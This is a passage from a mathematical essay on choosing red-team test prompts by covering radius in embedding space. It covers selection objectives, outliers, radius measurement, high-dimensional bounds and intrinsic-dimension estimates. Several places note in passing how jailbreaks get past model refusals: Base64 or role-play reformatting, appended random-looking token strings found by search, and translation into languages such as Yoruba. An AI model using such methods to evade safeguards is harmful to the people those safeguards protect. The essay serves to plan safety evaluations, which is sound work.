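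That comparison is between a radius of t and a radius of t/2, which can require very different numbers of tests in high dimension. *Clustering in metric spaces* (2013), a set of lecture notes, points out that the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover d-dimensional data is often about (1/ε)ᵈ. Halving the radius then multiplies the number of tests by 2ᵈ. With an intrinsic dimension of 10, an evaluator who has a radius to meet could pay for 1,024 times as many tests as necessary, so the factor-2 guarantee is weaker than it sounds.

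### Why the average is easier to improve

The covering radius depends on the worst-covered prompt, but many selection methods optimise for the typical one. In Mount's (2025) lecture on clustering, k-center minimises the largest distance from any point to its nearest centre, k-median minimises the sum of these distances, and k-means minimises the sum of their squares. Facility location selects tests from the pool to maximise the sum of each prompt's similarity to its nearest test. *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs* describes it as a remedy for outliers.

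The choice of criterion can change which prompts are selected. Suppose 50 prompts are at position 0, 49 are at position 2 and one is at position 10, and the evaluator can run two of them. Choosing {0, 2} gives an average distance of 0.08 but leaves the last prompt 8 from the nearest test. Choosing {0, 10} reduces the radius from 8 to 2 but raises the average distance to 0.98. K-means would also leave the last prompt far from either centre, since it places them at 0 and 2.16.

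The second test set is better if the prompt at 10 is a rare but effective attack, but the first is clearly better for estimating how the model behaves in ordinary use.

Average objectives also have the advantage of being submodular, which means that adding a given test helps less as the test set grows. Facility location is submodular because a new test helps a prompt only if it is more similar to the prompt than any test already chosen, and this gets harder as tests are added. On such objectives, a greedy algorithm, which always adds the test that improves the objective most, achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the largest possible improvement.

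As *Incremental space-filling design based on coverings and spacings* notes, the covering radius is not submodular, so this guarantee doesn't apply to it. The same test can reduce the radius more when it is added later. On the line, a single test at 4 gives a radius of 4, and adding a test at 0 leaves the radius unchanged because the prompt at 8 is still 4 away. But if there is already a test at 8 as well, adding the test at 0 cuts the radius from 4 to 2.

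Here, an algorithm that greedily minimised the radius would start with 4, the best single test, and then have no basis for choosing a second, because every candidate would leave the radius at 4. Farthest-first selection is greedy too, but it maximises the separation, and its guarantee comes from the pigeonhole argument instead of submodularity. *Incremental space-filling design* also constructs a submodular substitute for the covering radius, based on the whole distribution of distances to the nearest test. In experiments on cubes, greedy selection with this substitute gave smaller covering radii than farthest-first selection did.

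### The pull towards the edge

Maximising the separation between tests pushes them to the boundary, as it did with four tests in the square. On the line from 0 to 8, for example, the best maximin pair is {0, 8} and the best minimax pair is {2, 6}.

Maximin designs still cover the region fairly well. Pronzato and Müller prove that the covering radius of the best maximin design is no larger than its separation. If some point were farther than that from every test, replacing one of the two tests closest to each other with that point would increase the separation, or at least leave fewer pairs at the smallest distance.

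Pronzato suggests shrinking a maximin design towards the centre of the region to reduce its covering radius. This works in a cube, where any point can be a test, but moving a prompt's embedding towards the centre usually gives a point that isn't the embedding of any prompt. The prompts at the edge of a pool are also the ones least like the rest, and many of them may not be worth testing.

### Outliers, gibberish and duplicates

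*Improving Task Diversity* warns that k-center selection often picks isolated examples. The k-center objective causes this. If a prompt is more than R from every other prompt in the pool, no other prompt can cover it at radius R, so every design with a radius of R or less, including the optimal one, must include it.

Suppose a pool of 10,000 prompts scraped from the web includes 200 strings of gibberish, each more than 0.9 from every other prompt. An evaluator with 500 tests who wants a radius of 0.9 must use 200 of them on gibberish. Farthest-first selection will add all 200 strings before its radius falls to 0.9, and it will add them early unless the other prompts are also widely scattered. If the evaluator can run only the first 200 tests, most of them may contain no meaningful request.

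Exact duplicates don't affect a covering-radius design, because once one copy is chosen as a test, the others are at distance zero from it. They do affect k-means and facility location, which count every copy. If one template accounts for a thousand prompts in the pool, those methods put more tests near it.

Disguised duplicates are a problem for farthest-first selection. The same request may appear in plain English, in Base64, inside a long role-play template, or surrounded by leftover web markup. If the encoder puts these versions far apart, the method treats them as separate areas to cover. Some are worth testing separately, because a change of format alone can get past a model's refusals, but an evaluator will rarely want a test for each kind of stray markup.

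The obvious remedy is to clean the pool before selecting, but this changes what the guarantee covers. The factor of two then applies only to the prompts that remain. For the original pool, *Incremental space-filling design* contains a useful inequality, which in this setting reads

radius over the original pool ≤ radius over the cleaned pool + h,

where h is the largest distance from a removed prompt to the nearest remaining one. It follows from the triangle inequality, by going from the removed prompt to the nearest remaining prompt and from there to a test.

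Let h be the largest distance from a removed prompt to its nearest remaining prompt. Removing near-duplicates keeps h small. If h is 0.1, a covering radius of 0.6 over the cleaned pool means a radius of at most 0.7 over the original. Removing outliers makes h large, because they are far from the other prompts. The bound for the original pool is then too loose to be useful, and the evaluator has to describe the result as a claim about the cleaned pool.

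Automatic filters can also remove prompts that matter. Some attacks append apparently random characters to a request, and a gibberish filter may well discard these prompts. A filter that kept only English would have removed every prompt that led to an unsafe reply in Gaikwad's translation experiment. It is safer to keep the removed prompts in a second pool, review a sample by hand, and give the pool a fixed share of the tests.

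## Measuring the radius actually achieved

Over a finite pool, the evaluator can easily compute the exact covering radius of the chosen tests. With 2,000 tests and 100,000 candidates, a computer calculates 200 million distances, finds each candidate's distance to its nearest test, and takes the largest of these. For embeddings of length 1,000 this takes about 200 billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds. The calculation also identifies the worst-covered prompt, which the evaluator can then read. Farthest-first selection produces the same radius as it runs, along with a lower bound on the radius any other 2,000 tests could achieve.

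A continuous region is much harder, because it has infinitely many points to check.

### Why sampling underestimates the radius

According to Pronzato, the common shortcut is to replace the region with a finite set of check points, such as a regular grid, and report the largest distance from any check point to its nearest test. This distance never exceeds the true radius, because every check point belongs to the region. Unless one of the check points happens to be a worst-covered point, the reported distance is too small and the design looks better than it is.

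The error can be large. Zhigljavsky and Noonan analyse a design of 512 tests in a ten-dimensional cube whose sides run from −1 to 1. Each test's coordinates are all 1/2 or −1/2, and we can take the number of negative coordinates to be even. The worst-covered points are the corners with an odd number of negative coordinates. Such a corner differs from its nearest test by 1/2 in nine coordinates and by 3/2 in the tenth, so the covering radius is √(9/4 + 9/4) = √4.5, or about 2.12.

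Random check points almost never land near those corners. Only one in a thousand is more than 1.35 from its nearest test, and fewer than one in ten billion is more than 2 away. The largest distance in a sample of ten million would typically be about 1.8, which underestimates the covering radius by 15%.

Published radii can have the same weakness. Mak and Joseph evaluated their designs, in up to eight dimensions, on the first ten million points of a Sobol' sequence, which spreads points evenly through a cube. In eight dimensions, that is only about as dense as a grid with 7.5 points along each axis. The ranking of the designs is probably right, because all were checked at the same points, but the radii are only lower bounds on the true values.

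Adding check points reduces the worst-case error slowly. The error can be as large as the check points' own covering radius, so guaranteeing an error below 0.1 requires a check point within 0.1 of every point in the region. In a cube with sides of length 1, this takes at least 19,000 check points in five dimensions and 3.9 billion in ten.

### The exact method

If the region has flat sides, a computer can find the worst-covered point without searching the whole region. Assigning every point to its nearest test divides the region into Voronoi cells, one for each test, which also have flat sides. Along any straight line through a cell, the distance to the test may fall and then rise, but it never rises and then falls, so it is largest at a corner. The computer therefore lists the corners of every cell, and the covering radius is the largest distance from a corner to its nearest test.

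With four tests in the square, the cells are the four smaller squares. Together they have nine distinct corners, which are the nine worst-covered points.

An equivalent method joins tests whose Voronoi cells meet at a corner. This gives triangles in two dimensions and simplices with d + 1 corners in d dimensions, which together form the Delaunay triangulation. The sphere through the corners of a simplex has no test inside it, and its centre is a corner of the Voronoi cells. The boundary of the region needs extra work. For a cube, *Experimental Analysis of a Generalized Stratified Sampling Algorithm for Hypercubes* (2017) describes reflecting all the tests in every face before computing the cells, which turns 500 tests in ten dimensions into 10,500 points.

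Both methods fail in high dimension because there are too many corners. In *Voronoi Graph*, Sikorski and Heida (2024) counted the corners of cells around random points:

| Dimension | Average corners per cell |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 191 |
| 5 | 1,250 |
| 6 | 9,720 |
| 7 | 91,900 |

Going from d to d + 1 dimensions multiplies the number of corners per cell by roughly d + 2. If that growth continues, a cell in ten dimensions has around 90 million corners. Sikorski and Heida expect exact computation to become infeasible somewhere above ten dimensions, although small sets of points have fewer corners and can remain manageable in higher dimensions. *Into the Void* (Zhang, Estro and colleagues, 2025) found the Delaunay method impractical above seven dimensions even for 1,000 points.

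Because of this growth, *Covering of high-dimensional cubes and quantization* (Zhigljavsky and Noonan, 2020) calls computing the covering radius of any non-trivial design "very difficult" above about five dimensions. Zhigljavsky and Noonan instead aim to cover 90% or 95% of the cube, partly because checking full coverage numerically is not feasible in high dimensions.

A cleverer algorithm is unlikely to remove the difficulty. Even with a single test, measuring the radius means finding the point of the region farthest from that test. This is NP-hard for general flat-sided shapes described by their sides if the dimension can grow. Knauer, König and Werner (2013), in *Fixed Parameter Complexity and Approximability of Norm Maximization*, showed that brute force, whose running time grows like nᵈ for a shape with n sides in d dimensions, is essentially the best possible approach under a standard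 conjecture in complexity theory. A whole cube is an exception, because a computer can find its farthest corner one coordinate at a time. But the Voronoi cells inside a cube generally have slanted sides, so this method doesn't work on them.

The exact method is practical for prompts in a space like Munshi and colleagues' square, which has two named axes and at most 625 prompts. It is infeasible for embeddings with hundreds of coordinates. It also needs a region with known boundaries, and nobody knows the boundaries of the set of all prompt embeddings.

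### Approximate methods

Pronzato's survey describes two ways to get more out of a sample. The simpler one extrapolates from the largest sampled distances. If d₁ is the largest and d₁₀ the tenth largest, extreme-value theory gives an approximate 95% confidence interval for the true radius, from d₁ to

d₁ + c(d₁ − d₁₀).

The multiplier c is about 1.0 in two dimensions and 6.9 in ten, so the same gap between the sampled distances leaves much more uncertainty in ten dimensions. The interval's coverage also approaches 95% only as the sample grows. Pronzato warns that the interval is wide and the estimate poor unless the sample is very large.

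The other method moves the check points towards the holes. It discards the check point closest to the tests and replaces it with a copy of another. It then moves the copy in random steps, rejecting any step that would bring it as close to a test as the discarded point was. Repeating this concentrates the check points in the worst-covered parts of the region, where the same confidence interval becomes narrower.

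In Pronzato's timings with 50 tests, Voronoi cells were fastest in two and three dimensions, the Delaunay method in four, and the moving check points in five. Running time grew roughly exponentially with dimension for the exact methods, but only linearly for the moving check points. However, the survey covers only up to about ten dimensions, and the check points can miss a small, deep hole if none of them starts near it.

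Other methods look for holes without sampling the region evenly. *Active Nearest Neighbor Regression Through Delaunay Refinement* (Kravberg, Marchetti and colleagues, 2022) finds some of the Voronoi corners by random walks. Each walk starts at a test and moves in a random direction until it hits the boundary of the test's cell, then moves along that boundary until it hits another, and reaches a corner after d such moves. It then follows the edges to further corners. Zhang and colleagues release simulated particles that are repelled by known points at short range and attracted to them at long range. The particles settle in gaps, though not necessarily the largest.

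If either search finds a point in the region that is 0.8 from its nearest test, the covering radius is at least 0.8. Neither search can show that no worse point exists, so an upper bound needs a different argument. *Experimental Analysis of a Generalized Stratified Sampling Algorithm for Hypercubes* gives one for designs that divide a cube into boxes and put a test in each. Every point is then no farther from the test in its box than the box's farthest corner is. This rarely works for prompts, because many boxes in a cube around the embeddings would contain no prompt.

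### From the pool to the region

An evaluator who can compute the covering radius only over a pool of prompts can still relate it to a larger region. Let a be the tests' covering radius over the pool, and let b be the pool's covering radius in the region, which is the largest distance from any point in the region to the nearest prompt in the pool.

Every point of the region is within b of some prompt in the pool, and that prompt is within a of a test. By the same argument that linked a cleaned pool to the original one,

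radius over the region ≤ a + b.

Pronzato notes that the bound is sometimes exact, so in general nothing smaller than a + b will do.

If the pool lies inside the region, the radius over the region is at least a. It is also at least b, because the tests come from the pool and can't cover the region better than the whole pool does. The radius over the region is therefore at least the larger of a and b, and at most a + b.

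Suppose 2,000 tests achieve a radius of 0.3 over a pool of 100,000 English prompts, and the evaluator wants to make a claim about requests in any language. Here a is 0.3 and b is unknown, so the inequality does not yet give a numerical bound. A critic then translates a request into Yoruba and finds that its embedding is 0.9 from the nearest prompt in the pool. This shows that b and the radius over the region are both at least 0.9.

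If the evaluator increases the number of tests to 20,000, all from the same pool, a might fall to 0.2, but the Yoruba request is still at least 0.9 from every test. Testing all 100,000 prompts would reduce a to zero, but the radius over the region would still be b.

To reduce b, the evaluator has to add prompts to the pool, ideally from parts of the region where it has none. Simply making the pool bigger is inefficient even in the favourable case where its points are spread at random through a cube. *UVIP* (2021), a paper on evaluating reinforcement-learning algorithms, gives an upper bound on the covering radius of N random points in a d-dimensional cube. For a fixed dimension, the bound is proportional to

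(log N / N)^(1/d).

Increasing the pool from 10,000 points to a million reduces this bound by about a third in ten dimensions, but by only 19% in twenty. Enlarging a real pool can help even less, because another million English prompts might not include one closer to the Yoruba request than those already in the pool.

Measuring b is as hard as measuring any other covering radius over a continuous region. Held-out prompts can support a confidence statement about most of the prompts from their source, but not about the most distant one.

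### Signs of a misreported radius

The number of prompts included in the maximum should equal the size of the pool. Suppose an evaluator groups 100,000 prompts into clusters, takes all the tests from a cluster of 60,000, and reports the largest distance within that cluster. This leaves out 40,000 prompts, probably including the ones farthest from any test. Publishing the worst-covered prompt along with the radius makes the error easier to catch, because readers can look for a prompt in the pool that is farther from its nearest test.

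Some reports may give a mean or a percentile and call it the covering radius. In Zhigljavsky and Noonan's ten-dimensional design, the 99.9th percentile is 1.35 and the maximum is 2.12. Over a pool of 100,000 prompts, a 99th percentile leaves out the 1,000 worst-covered ones. Some algorithms, such as minimax clustering, minimise an average of the distances raised to a high power p. The pth root of that average is easier to mistake for the covering radius because it approximates the maximum, but Pronzato shows that it never exceeds the maximum over the same points. With p = 10 and 100,000 prompts, it could be as low as 32% of the maximum, so the evaluator should compute the maximum itself after the optimisation.

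Distances measured on a two-dimensional map of the embeddings are also unreliable. Zhang and colleagues point out that projections shrink empty space to pack the points together, and recommend looking for gaps in the original space. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions with the most variance, can never increase a distance. If two components retain 10% of the variance, the root-mean-square distance between prompts falls to 32% of its original value, and a large hole can disappear. Methods such as t-SNE and UMAP distort the space to keep neighbours together, so distances on their maps may be too large or too small. A map can still be a useful illustration if the evaluator computes the radius from the full embeddings.

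The hardest problem to spot is a pool that comes from the same process as the tests. Suppose a language model writes 10,000 jailbreak prompts from ten templates, and the evaluator selects 500 of them as tests. The radius over the other 9,500 may be very small and correctly calculated, but it mostly measures how repetitive the generator is. In the inequality, a is small, but b could have almost any value. The evaluator can check by taking prompts that the generator didn't write, such as user queries or attacks from another team, and measuring the distance from each one to its nearest test. If the largest of these distances is 1.1 and the reported radius is 0.2, any region that includes those prompts has a covering radius of at least 1.1.

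## How many prompts a small radius needs as dimension grows

The number of tests limits how small the covering radius can be, however well the evaluator places them. This lower limit is too small to matter in two or three dimensions, but in the hundreds of dimensions of a typical embedding it is so high that a million tests give a covering radius barely smaller than a single test does.

### The volume bound

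If n tests have a covering radius of r, then n balls of radius r centred on them cover the region. The balls' total volume must be at least the volume of the region, since overlaps and parts that stick out only waste volume. A ball of radius r in d dimensions has volume V_d rᵈ, where V_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1. So n V_d rᵈ ≥ vol(region), or

r ≥ (vol(region) / (n V_d))^(1/d).

Pronzato gives this bound for any region and any design. For four tests in the unit square, V₂ is π and the bound is √(1/(4π)), or about 0.282. The true minimum is higher, at 0.354, because discs can't cover a square without overlapping.

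If the region is a ball of radius 1, its volume is V_d and the volumes cancel, leaving r ≥ n^(−1/d). For a million tests, this lower bound is 0.25 in ten dimensions, 0.50 in twenty, and 0.98 in 768, a common embedding length. A single test at the centre of the ball already has a radius of 1, so in 768 dimensions the other 999,999 tests reduce the radius by less than 2%. Reducing it to 0.5 takes at least 2ᵈ tests, which is 1,024 in ten dimensions, about a million in twenty, and more than 10²³¹ in 768.

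### The same bound on a sphere

Encoders that output vectors of length one put every embedding on the surface of the ball. This changes the problem less than one might expect, because in high dimension nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface. Pronzato gives the share of the volume within ε of the surface as 1 − (1 − ε)ᵈ, which is 99.96% for ε = 0.01 and d = 768. But the tests must also be on the surface, so the evaluator can no longer put one at the centre.

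The points of the sphere within an angle φ of a test form a cap. For n caps to cover the sphere, each must take up at least 1/n of its area. If φ is below 90 degrees, the cap's share of the area is at most ½ sin^(d−1) φ. To see this, note that the rim of the cap has radius sin φ, and imagine a hemisphere of that radius sitting on the same rim. Both surfaces are convex and the hemisphere encloses the cap, so the hemisphere has the larger area, and its area is ½ sin^(d−1) φ times that of the whole unit sphere. Therefore

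n ≥ 2 / sin^(d−1) φ.

For d = 768 and a million tests, sin φ must be at least 0.983, so φ is at least 79 degrees and cos φ is at most about 0.18. Wherever the evaluator puts the tests, some direction has a cosine similarity of at most about 0.18 to all of them. *On some covering problems in geometry* (Naszódi, 2014) quotes a sharper estimate of cap areas, which lowers the bound to 0.17. With a billion tests, the simple bound rises only to 0.23.

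The table gives both bounds for a million tests.

| Dimension | Smallest possible radius in a unit ball | Highest possible cosine for the worst-covered direction | Smallest possible radius on a unit sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 1.02 |
| 768 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 1.28 |
| 4,096 | 0.997 | 0.08 | 1.36 |

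Real embeddings lie in a narrow cone, but this alone doesn't help much, because a useful radius has to be smaller there as well. Suppose the evaluator wants a test within 15 degrees of every point in a region that extends 30 degrees from a central direction. In 768 dimensions, this takes more than 10²¹⁹ tests, because the region's area is more than 10²¹⁹ times the area that one test covers.

### Why cleverer placement gains little

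The volume bound is only a lower limit, so the best achievable radius could in principle be much worse. It isn't. Mathematicians measure the waste in a covering by its density, the total volume of the balls divided by the volume they cover. A density of 1 would mean no overlap at all. In 1957 C. A. Rogers proved that equal balls can cover d-dimensional space with a density of at most

d ln d + d ln ln d + 5d.

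For d = 768 this density is about 10,400, but the radius depends only on its dth root. The 768th root of 10,400 is 1.012, so the radius has to be only 1.2% larger than the volume bound.

Károly Böröczky Jr. and Gergely Wintsche proved nearly the same density bound for caps on a sphere. Their bound implies that in 768 dimensions some set of a million tests has a covering radius of about 1.35 or less, while by the cap bound no such set has a radius below 1.28. The best possible placement could therefore reduce the radius by at most about 0.07 compared with that set. By the same bounds, putting a test within 60 degrees of every direction takes at least 10⁴⁹ tests, and fewer than 10⁵⁴ are enough.

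Naszódi proves these results by placing a very fine net of points on the sphere and then repeatedly adding the cap that covers the most uncovered points. By a theorem of Lovász and Stein, this greedy procedure uses at most 1 + ln m times as many caps as the best covering that allows fractions of caps, where m is the largest number of net points in any cap. Although m grows very quickly with the dimension d, its logarithm grows only about as fast as d ln d, which gives Rogers's leading term.

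Ilya Dumer's *Covering spheres with spheres* later reduced the density further, to about half of d ln d, by placing slightly smaller caps at random and then enlarging them to fill the gaps. The best known lower bound is proportional to d, and *Covering large-dimensional Euclidean spaces by random translates of a given convex body* (2025) calls closing the gap between the upper and lower bounds a major open problem. Li and Liu (2026), in *Nearly Sharp Bounds for Lattice Coverings by Convex Bodies*, showed that even coverings whose centres must form a lattice need a density only slightly above d log d in the worst case, improving on a previous upper bound of order d².

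None of this will help an evaluator, because even dividing the density by 768 would reduce the radius in 768 dimensions by only 0.9%. Random placement is also hard to beat. *On the Optimality of Random Partial Sphere Coverings in High Dimensions* (Hoehner and Kur, 2025) considers caps arranged in opposite pairs, with a total area equal to the sphere's. In the limit of high dimension, the best arrangement covers about 63% of the sphere, and randomly placed pairs do as well. All of these results also assume that a test can go anywhere on the sphere, whereas real tests have to be prompts.

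### When all distances are nearly equal

A related difficulty is that random points in high dimension are all about equally far apart. The cosine similarity of two random directions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, which is 0.036 in 768 dimensions, so almost every pair of unit vectors is between 1.34 and 1.49 apart. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with 10,000 distances between points drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. In 300 dimensions, most were around 25 and none was below 20. In three dimensions, the same experiment gives distances from almost zero to nearly three times the average.

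This makes the nearest test much less informative. Given a random direction in 768 dimensions and a million random tests, the nearest test is typically about 1.29 away and the average test is 1.41 away, so the nearest is only 9% closer than average. *Prediction hubs* points out that a little noise is then likely to change which point is nearest. For prompts, the noise could be a trivial rewording or a new version of the encoder.

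It also makes a radius less informative when reported as a percentile of the distances between random pairs. In this example, the worst-covered direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.17 to its nearest test, even though the radius of 1.29 is smaller than all but about one in a million of those distances. In high dimension, evaluators should report the ratio of the radius to the average distance along with the percentile.

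*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) found that as dimension grows, a few points, called hubs, appear in more and more of the other points' nearest-neighbour lists, while most points rarely appear in any. *GICDM* (2026) measured this in image encoders. In the least affected case, the top 1% of points appeared among other points' five nearest neighbours more than four times as often as average, and 10% of points never appeared. With another encoder and dataset, the figures were 10.4 times and 21%. If text encoders behave similarly, a few tests could be the nearest ones for a large part of the pool without being close to most of it.

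### Estimating how many dimensions text uses

Uniform points on a sphere are a poor model of real prompts, though. Points in a 4,096-dimensional space may still vary in only a few directions, just as a curved sheet of paper is two-dimensional in a three-dimensional room. If the embeddings of real text are like this, the evaluator only has to cover the lower-dimensional surface they lie on, and the exponent in the volume bound is that surface's intrinsic dimension k instead of the vector length d.

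The usual way to estimate k is a method called TwoNN, which Elena Facco and colleagues published in 2017. For each point, it uses the distance T₁ to the nearest neighbour and the distance T₂ to the second nearest. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, set out the derivation. Suppose the points spread evenly over a k-dimensional surface, at least on the scale of these two distances. Given T₂, the nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius T₂. The part of the ball within T₂/a of its centre has a share a^(−k) of the volume, so for any a ≥ 1,

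P(T₂/T₁ ≥ a) = a^(−k).

The mean of ln(T₂/T₁) is therefore 1/k, so the estimate of k is one divided by the average of ln(T₂/T₁) over all the points.

In two dimensions, a point's second-nearest neighbour is typically 65% farther away than its nearest, but in 20 dimensions it is typically only 5% farther. TwoNN estimates dimension from how close these two distances are to equal.

Tsukagoshi and Sasano applied it to their 10,000 Wikipedia texts and got estimates far below the number of vector coordinates for every encoder. The estimates for gte-Qwen2, whose vectors have 3,584 coordinates, were 10.8 with clustering instructions, 22.0 with classification instructions and 38.5 with instructions for judging similarity. The highest estimate was 81.4, for SFR-2 with instructions for search queries; its vectors have 4,096 coordinates. Keeping only the first 128 coordinates of each gte-Qwen2 vector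 hardly changed the estimates, which is further evidence that most of the coordinates are redundant.

An evaluator may want to cover only the variations of a single request, which seem to occupy even fewer dimensions than those texts on many subjects. McMillan, Talwar and Zhou (2026) studied this in *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering*, while analysing a method for generating synthetic data. They took a medical text, had the language model GPT-2 write 3,000 variations of it, and embedded them all in 768 dimensions. They then counted the directions needed to account for 80% of the squared differences from the original. For three texts, the count was at most about 20. It ranged from 10 to 21 when Mistral-7B wrote the variations and from 4 to 32 with Llama-3.2-1B, depending on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is.

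That count leaves out the directions that account for the remaining 20% of the squared differences. Even if the evaluator covered the counted directions perfectly, the root-mean-square distance in the other directions would still be about 45% (√0.2) of the original. A radius much smaller than that requires covering more directions than the estimates suggest.

### The cost of halving the radius

McMillan and colleagues also use a definition of dimension based on covering. A set has doubling dimension k if, for every r, 2ᵏ balls of radius r/2 can cover any ball of radius r. An evaluator whose n tests cover the set at radius r can then reach r/2 with 2ᵏn tests, by replacing each ball with 2ᵏ smaller ones. The volume bound puts the minimum at about the same number, because in k dimensions a ball of half the radius has 1/2ᵏ of the volume. If the set fills its k dimensions fairly evenly, halving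 the radius therefore multiplies the number of tests needed by roughly 2ᵏ.

The table applies this rule to Tsukagoshi and Sasano's estimates. The last column shows the effect of running a thousand times as many tests.

| Encoder and instruction | Estimated dimension | Factor in tests to halve the radius | Radius after 1,000 times as many tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| gte-Qwen2, clustering | 10.8 | 1,800 | 53% of the original |
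| gte-Qwen2, classification | 22.0 | 4 million | 73% |
| gte-Qwen2, similarity | 38.5 | 4 × 10¹¹ | 84% |
| SFR-2, search queries | 81.4 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 92% |

These factors are far smaller than 2⁷⁶⁸, but even at the lowest estimate, an evaluator whose 1,000 tests give a radius of 0.8 would need about 1.8 million to halve it to 0.4. With k = 22, cutting the radius by even 10% takes ten times as many tests.

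A finite pool limits how many prompts a small radius needs, since testing every prompt reduces the radius to zero, but this limit may not save much testing. If 10,000 prompts fill a 22-dimensional ball evenly, the typical distance from a prompt to its nearest neighbour is about two thirds of the ball's radius. Most prompts then have no other prompt within half the ball's radius, so the evaluator would have to test most of the pool to get the covering radius that low.

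The instruction that gives the lowest dimension may remove distinctions that matter for testing. Tsukagoshi and Sasano suggest that clustering and classification embeddings have fewer dimensions because those tasks need only the details that separate classes, whereas search and similarity need finer distinctions. If an encoder puts a harmless request and a harmful one at nearly the same point, the region is easier to cover, but the smaller radius provides less information about the target model.

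### How far to trust the estimates

Halving the radius multiplies the number of prompts needed by a factor that doubles with each extra dimension. An error of ten in the estimated dimension, which is quite possible, therefore changes this factor about a thousandfold.

TwoNN works well at low dimension. In *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025), it estimated the dimension of a ten-dimensional sphere as 9.2 from 625 points and 9.5 from 5,000. At higher dimension it tends to underestimate, because real samples are too sparse. Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points from balls of known dimension and found that the underestimate grew drastically as the true dimension rose. In *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings*, Kataiwa, Hakaze and Ohki (2025) tested a related estimator that uses five neighbours. It gave 130 for 100,000 random points that filled 300 dimensions, and 13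 to 25 for word embeddings of length 300. The low dimension of text therefore isn't just an artefact of the method, but the true figures could be considerably higher.

Noise can instead make the estimate too high. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) tested TwoNN on 500 points from spheres of one to eight dimensions, with a little noise in all 32 coordinates. The estimates were 2 to 18 times too high, including 18.7 for a one-dimensional circle. The two nearest neighbours can be so close together that noise accounts for most of the distance between them.

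Schulte and Rügamer also make the more basic objection that the estimates typically rise through the early layers of a network, even though most neural networks can't increase intrinsic dimension because they have a finite Lipschitz constant. They conclude that the estimates reflect how widely the variance is spread across directions and don't track the true dimension, even in relative terms.

Text has dimension zero in the strict mathematical sense because there are only countably many prompts. At small enough distances, a prompt has no neighbours, so an intrinsic dimension for text can only describe a range of distances, and its value can depend on that range. *Derivation of the Sample-Size Scaling of TWO-NN Intrinsic-Dimension Estimates from Molecular Dynamics* (2026) explains that a larger sample brings the nearest neighbours closer, so the estimate reflects finer detail and can change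 even though the distribution hasn't. In that study's simulated molecules, low estimates from small samples reflected only the directions visible at that scale.

TwoNN measures dimension at the distance between neighbouring texts in the sample, which may be very different from the radius at which the evaluator wants to cover the pool. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to more distant neighbours, which shows how the estimate changes with scale. The estimate can change a lot if the pool forms clusters. With 5,000 well-separated topics, covering the pool at any radius smaller than the gaps between them takes at least 5,000 test prompts, even if each topic has a dimension of only 3.

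Farthest-first selection offers a more direct check, since it records the covering radius at every number of tests. If n₁ tests give a radius of r₁ and a larger number n₂ gives r₂, the dimension over that range is roughly

k ≈ ln(n₂/n₁) / ln(r₁/r₂).

For example, if going from 500 to 5,000 tests reduces the radius from 0.90 to 0.75, then k is about 12.6, and halving the radius again from 0.75 would take roughly 6,000 times as many tests. This estimate uses the distances the evaluator cares about and assumes nothing about nearest neighbours. It is approximate because farthest-first selection can give a radius up to twice the smallest possible, and the estimate of k is too low once the tests make up a large part of the pool.

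### Prompts that are unlike ordinary text

All of these estimates describe ordinary text written by people or language models. Tsukagoshi and Sasano used only English Wikipedia and did not examine how the results depend on length, subject or language. Encyclopedic text may have a lower dimension than fiction or opinion. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues, 2025) reports average dimensions of about 8 for scientific writing, 9 for encyclopedic text and 10.5 for fiction and opinion, although it measures a different quantity, the dimension of the cloud of token vectors inside a single text. Many attacks on chatbots take the form of stories and role-play, so their dimension may be higher than the Wikipedia estimates suggest.

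Attackers also use search programs that try strings of tokens until the target model complies, and the resulting prompts often don't read like language. Pedashenko and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension of broken text fell well outside the normal range. It was very low for repetitive text and very high for disconnected text. Nobody seems to have measured the intrinsic dimension of a large set of machine-optimised prompts in a sentence encoder's space.

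The closest evidence comes from images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until an image classifier assigned at least 90% confidence to a class such as "cat". They then estimated the dimension of the set of images that the classifier accepted. Each image had 3,072 pixel values. The TwoNN estimator gave a dimension of about 20 for natural images of one class and at least 500 for the accepted images. A second measure, which counts the directions with substantial variance, gave about 10 for the natural images and 3,060 for the accepted ones. So the set of inputs that produced a given behaviour was far larger than the set of natural examples.

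The problem may be less severe for text. A program can change a pixel by a tiny amount but has to replace a whole token, and Salvatore and colleagues worked with raw pixels rather than an encoder's output. A sentence encoder might also map most gibberish to a small region. But there are so many possible token strings that an evaluator can't assume this without checking.

If optimised prompts do spread out more than ordinary ones, they determine how many tests it takes to cover both. Schulte and Rügamer note that a union of sets has the dimension of its highest-dimensional part. Suppose ordinary prompts have dimension 20 and optimised prompts have dimension 60. Halving the radius then takes about a million times as many tests for ordinary prompts alone, and about 10¹⁸ times as many for both together.

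Covering the ordinary prompts more finely wouldn't help with the rest. Salvatore and colleagues calculate the distance from a random image to an ellipsoid, a toy model of the set of images a classifier accepts. In 3,072 dimensions, the expected squared distance to a low-dimensional ellipsoid is about 500, compared with 512 between two random images. If ordinary prompts formed such an ellipsoid, even tests that covered all of it would leave a random point nearly as far from the closest test as from another random point.

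To check whether this is a problem for a particular encoder, an evaluator can embed a few hundred optimised attacks and measure the distance from each to the nearest ordinary prompt. If these distances are similar to those between neighbouring ordinary prompts, the low estimates may also apply to attacks of that kind. If they are much larger, the evaluator needs a separate pool for the attacks and a separate estimate of its dimension.

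## From a radius to a claim about the model's behaviour

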